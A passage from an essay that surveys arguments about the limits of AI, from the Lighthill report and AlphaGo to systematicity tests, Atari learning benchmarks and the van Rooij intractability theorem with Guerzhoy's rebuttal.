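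Michie made a similar point with an analogy. Aerodynamics links aircraft engineering to the study of birds, and wind tunnels are just equipment for testing it. He saw robots likewise as equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, though he admitted that this theory was still primitive.

### McCarthy and the televised debate

The BBC also televised Lighthill's debate with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The programme's billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers.

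In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy asked why anyone should call the field a failure after only twenty-five years. He also defended using chess as a simple test case, as geneticists use fruit flies, and asked, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?"

McCarthy set out his case more fully in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, studying problem solving apart from its applications and its biology. He argued that the nature of a problem matters more than who is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

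McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on chess. Like Lighthill, the first chess programmers had thought that the formula for scoring positions mattered most. Experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine the right line of play, so choosing which lines to search was even more important than scoring the resulting positions.

But McCarthy did not think his field was in good shape. He thought too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new, without explaining how the program worked or what they had learned from it. Others had invented a method, such as the General Problem Solver, and published predictions that would have come true only if it had been as general as they believed. These admissions support much of Lighthill's account of the past, but not his conclusion that the central research should give way to neighboring fields.

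### What happened to the funding

By the usual account, Lighthill's report killed British AI and began the first "AI winter," a period of low funding and confidence. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

Alonso thinks the winter was "rather mild," noting that the SRC set up a standing AI panel in 1974, and that it continued to award grants to Edinburgh researchers, including Michie. Edinburgh and Sussex started their first AI courses in 1974–75, and the AI society held its first conference and gained members. The loss of confidence is well documented, but the story of a complete collapse is false. Neither Bushell nor Alonso gives yearly totals for AI grants, so we can't tell from their accounts how far spending fell.

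Edinburgh's troubles also had causes other than the report. Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining researchers were quarreling over administration and access to computers before Lighthill started work. Lighthill later claimed that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish.

The American military, which paid for much of the country's AI research, had a reason to cut basic AI research whatever Lighthill wrote, because Congress had been pressing it since 1969 to concentrate on work of direct military use. Some people still blame him for cuts in the United States as well.

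British support recovered in the early 1980s under a new name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems." Needham helped make the case for it in 1982. According to Alonso, he argued that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would have been wrong by 1982.

### AlphaGo

In 1972 nobody had a good way for a program to learn its own heuristics for a hard game. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, showed in 2016 how well such learning could work. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible games.

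AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. One network learned which moves were worth considering. It trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players until it could predict the next move 57 percent of the time, then improved by playing against itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a position. The program followed the most promising moves, estimated how good the resulting positions were, and spent more time on the lines that turned out well.

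In a simplified example, six moves with 250 choices each can be played in about 244 trillion ways. If a network narrows each choice to five moves, only 15,625 sequences remain. Another network can judge the final positions, so the program does not have to continue to the end of the game. AlphaGo did not use a fixed cutoff of five, but it reduced the search in the same two ways. It had learned both to judge positions, which Lighthill emphasized, and to choose moves, which McCarthy thought more important.

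AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In the game it lost, Lee played a move to which the program had assigned an extremely low probability. Learned guidance makes search manageable by leaving most possibilities unexamined, so the search can still miss a winning move.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, started with the rules and no human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. This convincingly answers Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence in a game program comes from its programmers. AlphaGo Zero's programmers designed the learning method but did not specify what makes a position good.

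Computers' success at Go is a much weaker answer to Lighthill's main claim, which was about general-purpose programs. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a computer can play millions of practice games and learn from every result. Everyday problems rarely have either, and a program trained only on Go cannot plan a trip. Large language models are a better answer, because a single model can discuss almost any subject, write software and prove theorems. They have also learned from vast amounts of text without having to try every combination of the facts in it. Lighthill was right that the general methods of 1972 would fail on large problems, but the combinatorial explosion was a much weaker argument against general-purpose machines themselves.

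## The view that neural networks lack essential parts of human thought

Learning got AlphaGo and large language models past the limits that Lighthill described. But since the late 1980s another group of skeptics, many of them cognitive scientists, has argued that neural networks lack something that human minds have. Their evidence is usually a test that networks fail. Such a failure may mean that networks cannot do the task, or only that networks trained in the usual way, with nothing added, don't do it yet.

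### John and the girl

In the 1980s many psychologists took up neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such models fail to explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this basic property of thought systematicity.

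A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Anyone who can say the first in their native language can also say the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. A symbolic program has a symbol each for John, loving and the girl, and a rule for combining them, so it can produce both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". In a simple network, one unit might stand for the whole of the first thought and another for the whole of the second, so the network could easily have one thought without the other. Its reasoning could also have odd gaps. It might conclude that John went to the store when told that John and Mary went, or that John and three other people went, but not when told that John and two others went.

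They knew that a researcher could always add the missing unit. They wanted a mechanism that would make every mind systematic, and the only one they knew of was symbol processing. They accepted that a network could carry out symbol processing, as the brain perhaps does, but thought the network would then explain only how the symbols run on neurons. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists, who need to explain systematicity to have an adequate theory of the mind but don't have a rival theory if they explain it by implementing symbols.

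This is a strong argument against the view that units and connections alone explain the human mind, but it doesn't show that a network can't be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn also regarded learning in networks as little more than recording which things occur together. If training could reliably make a network systematic, the training would be the mechanism they asked for.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to repeat those and some even numbers they had not seen, but they got every odd number wrong. For 15 (1111 in binary), they output 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training never required the networks to output a 1 as the last digit. The examples fit two rules equally well, "repeat the number" and "repeat the number but end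 with 0." People choose the first without hesitation, and Marcus concluded that networks of this type couldn't go beyond the range of their examples.

### Learning to "dax"

Networks had improved a great deal by the time the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested them again in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The networks had to translate commands into actions. "Jump left," for example, means turning left and then jumping. The set, called SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from only 13 words.

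When the networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best of them got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Even training on 4 percent of the commands, about 840, was enough for 93 percent accuracy. But when the networks trained only on commands that take up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that take more, the best result was 20.8 percent. The last test was the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run left." A person who learns a new verb, "to dax," immediately knows what "dax twice" means, but the networks failed badly when they had to combine "jump" with words they had already learned.

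Other researchers questioned how much these results meant. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up that tested familiar words in new combinations, reports considerable generalization alongside systematic failures. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network design that did much better on the "jump" test, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) discusses another design that improved results but made errors with no consistent pattern, as if the network had not fully learned any of the rules. By 2019, it was hard to blame the failures on neural networks in general.

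Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then changed the training rather than the design. They trained a small transformer, the standard design for language models, on 100,000 tiny invented languages. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to work out further instructions. Memorizing what a word meant was useless, because it meant something else in the next language.

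People and the network took the same test, in which they had to work out the meanings of made-up words from examples. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, "fep" means repeating the previous circle three times, and "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side of it. "Wif fep kiki dax" therefore means one red circle followed by three green ones. After 14 examples, 25 people answered 80.7 percent of the new questions correctly, and the network answered 82.4 percent correctly. A network with a similar type of training got 0.22 percent of the "jump" commands in SCAN wrong, while a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 percent wrong.

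This refutes the claim that networks can't be systematic without built-in symbols. It is much weaker evidence that the network thinks like a person. Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training, at about the rates people made them, so the similar scores are partly a result of the design. They also write that the network does not automatically handle forms of generalization it has not practiced, and it failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences. Its training used 100,000 artificial grammars, which is not how children learn to speak.

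### The Frostbite comparison

Lake thought networks lacked other abilities besides combining familiar parts. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) listed the missing abilities in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, drawing on research on children and adults. Infants already have some intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist. They also have some intuitive psychology, so they see other people as having goals. As they grow, people build causal models, which explain why things happen and not just what usually happens next. They build these models quickly because of compositionality (making new ideas out of old parts) and learning to learn (using earlier tasks to master new ones faster).

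They analyzed the example of *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari video game, most closely. The player must build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then get inside before time runs out, while avoiding the water, bears and other dangers. A player who knows what ice, bears and igloos are can guess much of this from the screen.

DeepMind's game-playing network, DQN, had none of this knowledge. It played for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the two hours a professional game tester practiced, and reached less than 10 percent of the tester's score. An improved version eventually reached 83 percent, but after two hours of play it was below 3.5 percent, hardly better than pressing buttons at random. Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play. Within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single games, compared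 with the tester's average of 4,335.

People can also change their goal without further practice. Someone who has learned *Frostbite* can try to get the lowest score, or to beat a friend only narrowly, to avoid embarrassing them. DQN had learned only which actions led to a high score and would have needed retraining.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to the game with years of experience and DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. The numbers therefore measure how useful prior knowledge is, not who would learn faster from the same starting point. They also don't show whether people must build that knowledge into a machine or the machine can learn it. Lake and colleagues thought future networks might acquire these abilities either way, so their claim was about the networks of 2016. They added that the claim had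 little bearing on researchers who weren't trying to imitate people.

### What programs can learn in two hours

Researchers soon made quick learning a standard test. They let a program play each of 26 Atari games for about two hours, then place its score on a scale where random play gets 0 percent and a person gets 100. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues credit EfficientZero with learning as efficiently as people, and their own program scored above the human level without such a model. It used a larger network, learned from each experience many times and regularly reset part of what it had learned, so that its earliest experiences did not have too much influence.

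That is remarkable progress from 924 hours, but these are averages over many games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 156.6 percent for its program but a median of only 71.3, so the program did worse than the human tester in at least half the games, and huge scores in a few others raised its mean. On *Frostbite* it got 722 points, about 15 percent on the human scale. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares eight programs, and none scored above 1,476 on that game. The two papers report different scores for DreamerV3, 3,377 and 909 points, but even the higher one is well below the tester's.

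With enough practice, networks can outperform people in every game tested. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program that needed 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play, to beat the human score in all 57 games of a larger set.

Lake's criticism has therefore held up surprisingly well for *Frostbite*, at least among the programs in these comparisons, but much less well for Atari games in general. There has also been progress in sharing what a network learns across games. DQN needed a separately trained network for every game, while *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a single model that averages 110.4 percent of the human score. But all of these programs still learn about ice floes from scratch, so they don't test whether a network with broad experience could pick up a new game as people do. François Chollet's ARC tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles, come closer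 to measuring that.

### Marcus's ten limits

In 2018, Marcus, a psychologist who had been criticizing neural networks for twenty years, published the best-known list of their weaknesses. It was about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

Several of his ten limits were about learning. Networks needed thousands or even billions of examples, but a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 immediately knows whether she has one. Networks also had trouble applying what they learned to new situations, and a program that had mastered the game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. They made little use of what people already knew, such as Newton's laws, and they worked best in stable settings like the game of Go, where the rules never change.

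Other criticisms were about reasoning. Networks had no natural way to represent a clause inside a clause. They had trouble with the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary," and with the inferences that depend on it. They could learn that taller children know more words, but not that growing taller isn't the cause.

The remaining limits were practical. It was hard to see why a network gave an answer, to trust the answer, or to build reliable larger systems out of networks. In one experiment that Marcus cites, researchers added distracting sentences to passages that sixteen programs had to answer questions about, and average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent.

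Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's list contain the words "thus far," and he wrote that he did not want to abandon deep learning. He thought it was one tool among many and would not lead to AGI on its own. The list was therefore mostly a criticism of the methods of 2018, although he expected them to stop making progress.

Language models can now handle many of his examples. He asked whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. A current language model answers that question easily, uses "schmister" correctly after one definition and can explain the difference between John's two promises. However, it can learn a word from one definition only because it has already trained on far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime.

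The same thing had already happened on a smaller scale with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* points out that newer versions quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus answered that GPT-3 was better than its predecessor but still had no "cognitive models of the world," only more data about how people use words.

Marcus had a point, since a program can give the right answer for the wrong reason. But if fixing errors never counts against his diagnosis, the diagnosis needs a separate test. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses such a test for games. Some programs learn a model of the game and practice inside it. The researchers freeze that model, train a new player entirely inside it and then test that player in the real game. If the model is accurate, the new player should do well.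 As the title suggests, a strong player can have a weak model. That supports Marcus's distinction between performance and understanding, though it does not show how good the models inside language models are.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Marcus criticized the technology, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more concerned with how people judge it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed the field's repeated overconfidence on four mistaken assumptions.

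One assumption Mitchell disputes is that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. Her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3, which somebody had called a "step toward general intelligence." She was right about Deep Blue, whose methods were of little use outside chess. The description of GPT-3 now looks fairly reasonable, because the language models that followed it can do a much wider range of work.

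Another mistaken assumption is that tasks people find easy must be easy for machines. People are hardly aware of the work involved in seeing a room or walking along a crowded sidewalk, so they underestimate these tasks and are too impressed when machines play chess. This is a good warning, but which tasks are hard for machines can change quickly. Mitchell's list of the hardest challenges includes carrying on a conversation, which language models now do well.

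Mitchell also warned against describing programs in human terms, an idea she took from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott advised programmers not to name part of a program "UNDERSTAND." He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. By 2021, programs had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension," sometimes by using statistical patterns in the questions, and news outlets had run headlines saying that computers read better than people.

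The fourth assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and she doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from them. Like Dreyfus's similar argument, her argument counts mainly against human-like AI.

None of the four shows that networks have a permanent limit, and Mitchell left open whether more layers and more data would be enough. She thought networks mainly lacked common sense, in which she included infants' basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people, as well as the ability to form abstract ideas and analogies. Her list is close to Lake's, and like him she recommended learning from how children develop.

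### What critics still find missing

By 2025 Marcus was attacking language models in particular. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he pointed to their failures at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With eight disks, this takes at least 255 moves. Marcus granted that people often fail too, because they lack the memory, but he did not expect systems that can't solve such a puzzle to "solve physics."

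The puzzle is a fair test of reliability, because a single mistake in 255 moves ruins the solution. It is a less convincing test of understanding, because a current language model can write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Whether this weakens Marcus's argument depends on what he means by a network alone. He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and a network that writes and runs a program is arguably an example. In an essay quoted in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), Marcus observed that Amazon, Google DeepMind and apparently even OpenAI were already moving toward hybrids. He also called for "a return to the cognitive sciences."

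Marcus's position on language models has hardened, however. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* summarizes his view as that AGI requires abandoning them and starting over. In April 2026 he said he would rather the next trillion dollars go to new, hybrid approaches than to language models.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, shares some of these doubts. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI and that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence. He complained that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart." LeCun is one of several prominent researchers working on world models, which Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026)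 describes as an attempt to simulate the physical world, or at least a useful approximation of it.

Lake and his colleagues had asked for much the same thing in 2016, so part of the field now agrees with the critics on this point. The remaining dispute is about where the model should come from. In Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025), Marcus argues that people should program some of the rules of the world into the machine. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks machines should learn those rules for themselves.

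Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, is another gap. Marcus's worry about changing worlds was an early version of this criticism. His example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted the spread of flu from people's searches and did well at first, but completely missed the peak of the 2013 season. The network that learned what "dax" and "kiki" meant has a similar limitation. Its connections stayed fixed during the test, so it could use the new words only while the examples were in its input. Language models ordinarily work this way too. They can follow a new definition throughout a conversation, but they start the next conversation without it unless someone saves it for them or retrains them. Neisser complained in 1963 that programs did not grow through their own thinking, and saved notes and retraining only partly address that complaint.

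## The view that learning a human-like mind from data is computationally infeasible

Marcus and Lake described things that the neural networks of their time could not do, and engineers could reply by training better ones. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no amount of better training will produce a human-like mind in practice. They offer a mathematical proof that learning to behave like a person from examples of human behavior would take an astronomical amount of time and data, whatever the learning method. They don't deny that a computer could think in principle, because they grant that thinking may be a form of computation.

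### What "intractable" means

A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem. Suppose a shipper wants to divide some parcels between two trucks so that both carry exactly the same weight. Trying every division runs into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, because each extra parcel doubles the number of divisions. The table shows how long this would take a computer that checks a million divisions per second. The last column shows how long the same computer would need if it could solve the problem for *n* parcels in *n*<sup>3</sup> steps.

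| Parcels | Possible divisions | Time to try them all | Time for *n*<sup>3</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.0005 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 550 billion | 6 days | 0.06 seconds |
| 60 | 576 quadrillion | 18,000 years | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 20 quadrillion years | 1 second |

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every set of parcels, though it is quick to check a proposed division by weighing the two loads. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The parcel problem is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling and routing. Almost all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

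NP-hardness concerns the worst case, because a fast method has to work for every possible set of parcels, but particular sets can be easy. If a hundred parcels all weigh the same, the shipper puts fifty on each truck. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms up to 50, a standard method settles the question in a few hundred thousand steps, which takes a computer less than a second.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

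Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like or human-level AI by machine learning. They call her task AI-by-Learning and make it much easier than a real engineer's. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right distribution, so each kind of situation turns up as often as it should. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that does what she wants is also guaranteed to exist.

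In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behavior is a string of fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of those that people might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia receives a way of sampling from the distribution and a limit *K* on the size of her program. She must produce a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

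Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behavior at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if people might display ten of 1,000 possible behaviors in a given situation, random choice is right 1 percent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program has to be right only 1.01 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work reliably either, and could produce such a program in only one attempt out of a hundred.

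### The proof

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a long list of strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. It is guaranteed that either some fast program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The problem is to determine which is true.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, although it looks easy because the two cases are so different. The list doesn't come with the program, and someone who fails to find one can't tell whether none exists or they just haven't found it.

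Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, set *K* equal to *k*, and run her method on samples from the list.
2. Test the resulting program on new samples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
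4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to find a program that at least beats chance whenever a perfect program exists. If no perfect program exists, the method can't find a program that beats chance by enough to matter. Checking how well its program performs would therefore almost always give the right answer about whether a perfect program exists. Each step is fast, so the whole procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method cannot exist, and call this the Ingenia Theorem.

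### Decoys

Companies train AI systems in months, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that these systems must have failed at the task, however impressive they look. They expect any system built in "the next few decades or so" to be at best a "decoy," something people mistake for a mind. It will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations," and careful testing will expose it. They also reject building language, reasoning and perception separately. If engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they could build the whole quickly.

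They also conclude that anyone who claims human-level AI is inevitable in practice needs a search method that is known to finish in a reasonable time, and that nobody has shown they have one. This is correct, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### What they want AI to be for

Van Rooij and colleagues want to return to using AI as a set of tools for developing psychological theories, which is partly how Simon saw it. But they think he and other early researchers wrongly assumed that if thinking is computation, people can program it. They call the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it "makeism."

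They propose that a psychologist should instead state a human ability as an exact problem, with inputs and outputs, and then work out mathematically whether anything could solve it in a realistic time. For example, one theory might be that people running errands always find the shortest route. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, so the theory can't be true of every list of errands. The psychologist might revise it to say that people find a fairly short route, or that they find the shortest one only when the shops are in a few clusters. Each revision makes a different prediction, which the psychologist can test in an experiment without building a machine that runs errands.

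They don't expect this to be quick. In a related 2021 paper, *How Hard is Cognitive Science?*, Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues considered psychologists who had complete and error-free data. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), they found that working out the mental processes behind the data would still be intractable, and in some cases impossible. Newell had hoped that more complete models would get psychology out of its game of 20 questions. On this view, there is no efficient general procedure for finding the right theory, so psychologists have to guess at theories and then examine them carefully.

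The proposal is sensible, and it doesn't depend on the Ingenia Theorem, because psychologists can check whether a theory requires an impossible amount of computation even if engineers build a human-level machine.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof is about the wrong problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people. The situations and behaviors in the formal problem can be any strings. Someone could replace "what a person would do" with "what this photograph shows," and the same proof would appear to establish that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Computers learned to do that years ago. It would also appear to rule out learning to tell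 bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial.

Guerzhoy traces the error to the distribution of examples. Dr. Ingenia's task, as described, is to learn from examples of human behavior, but the proof takes its examples from an arbitrary list of labeled strings and requires her method to work on that list too. A method could work very well on human behavior and fail on arbitrary lists. The contradiction arises only if her method can learn from every distribution that a computer could sample quickly.

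That task is much harder than learning to behave like a person. It is close to the standard model of learning in theoretical computer science. Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) explain that a learner in this model must handle every target function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, and every distribution of examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples. Codes are one case, since a good code is easy to use but designed to be hard to work out.

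Human behavior is highly structured. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and an English speaker's sentences mostly obey English grammar. A learner that exploits such regularities has an easier task. Some learning methods suit particular kinds of data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. Nobody has proved that a suitable design exists for human behavior in general, but to show that learning a human-like mind from data is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues needed to prove that there is no such design.

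They argued that their idealizations make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Perfect data do make her task easier, but having to learn from arbitrary distributions makes it harder. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on the difficulty of the real task.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample from quickly. This excludes some strange cases but keeps many others that have nothing to do with people, such as strings scrambled by a cryptographic function.

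A more promising repair starts from people's ability to follow instructions. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can, including one that scrambles a message. Some human behavior would then be as hard to learn as anything in the proof. Guerzhoy answers that people may in practice carry out only familiar procedures, and that if the examples include the written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the examples leave out a secret key, neither a learner nor another person can predict the coded message, so failing to predict it is no sign that a machine lacks a human-like mind.

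Before the paper appeared in its final form, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, reported that van Rooij had presented the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models." That condition makes the claim more defensible but also much weaker, because engineers and psychologists make such assumptions all the time. The dispute is about whether good enough assumptions exist.

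In June 2026, *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a short review by van Rooij and Guest. They repeat the theorem as an established result, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human thought and behavior in any reliable way, although they allowed in a footnote that such systems may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. In the published version, they write "cannot realistically approximate" and limit the claim to abilities that work across many domains.

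### Which steps hold

The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance works if AI-by-Learning means learning from arbitrary distributions. The step from arbitrary distributions to human behavior fails for the reason Guerzhoy gives, and the prediction about decoys depends on that step.

Children are further evidence against the step. A child learns to talk and behave like the people around her within a few years, from far worse data than Dr. Ingenia's, because evolution has given her a brain that is good at learning this. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers all learning methods, including the child's, so if it applied to human behavior, she could not learn it either. This would be true even if, as they could reply, evolution needed an enormous amount of time to find such a brain.

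The low bar makes the theorem stronger as mathematics, because even a feeble imitation of an arbitrary distribution is infeasible. But it also makes the intended claim about people easier to refute, because a machine only has to do slightly better than chance. Suppose a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a person might plausibly continue a given sentence with any of ten. Random choice would produce a plausible word 0.02 percent of the time. Current models do so almost every time, in conversations on almost any subject, which is not a well-circumscribed task. Writing is only part of human behavior, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well.

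Even a sound version of the theorem would not establish when human-like AI could be achieved. NP-hardness describes how fast the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but not how long the problem takes to solve at any particular level of complexity. To conclude that nobody will succeed within decades, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate how complex human situations are and how much computation each level of complexity requires. They assert that realistic situations are complex enough to require an astronomical amount of computation, but their proof contains neither estimate.

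The theorem is also about imitation, since Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and didn't have to choose the moves people would choose. AI could reach human level in a similar way, by doing the work well without having to do what a person would have done. So even if the proof applied to human behavior, it would mainly be an argument against human-like AI.

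Van Rooij and Guest have a better reason for calling AI systems decoys, at least as theories of the mind. They point out that people could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. A tide table can be accurate without including anything about the moon's pull. Similarly, a program that predicts what people will do may work quite differently from a person. This is a good argument against treating a language model as an explanation of human thought, but it applies only if the model imitates people well, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

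### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of human behavior, but Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that anyone could collect even adequate ones. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They hold that a computer can only run a mathematical model, that human intelligence comes from a complex system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior.

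Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of the argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Players who start with $100 have $105 on average after one round and about $265 after twenty. But a player who wins ten of the twenty rounds and loses ten ends up with about $35. A few very lucky players raise the average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

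Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much less regular way than this gamble. A learning program relies on future situations coming from the same distribution as its training examples. If people keep creating new kinds of situations, good results in training "provide no guarantee" of good results later.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, had already replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They wrote that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model," but to prove impossibility they would also have to rule out unknown types. Rapaport doubts that they considered even all the known possibilities, since they listed three types of computable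 logic and he could easily name three more.

He also questions why a machine would need a perfect model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have either. A car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. People hold conversations without being able to predict exactly what the other speaker will say, and a machine might do the same.

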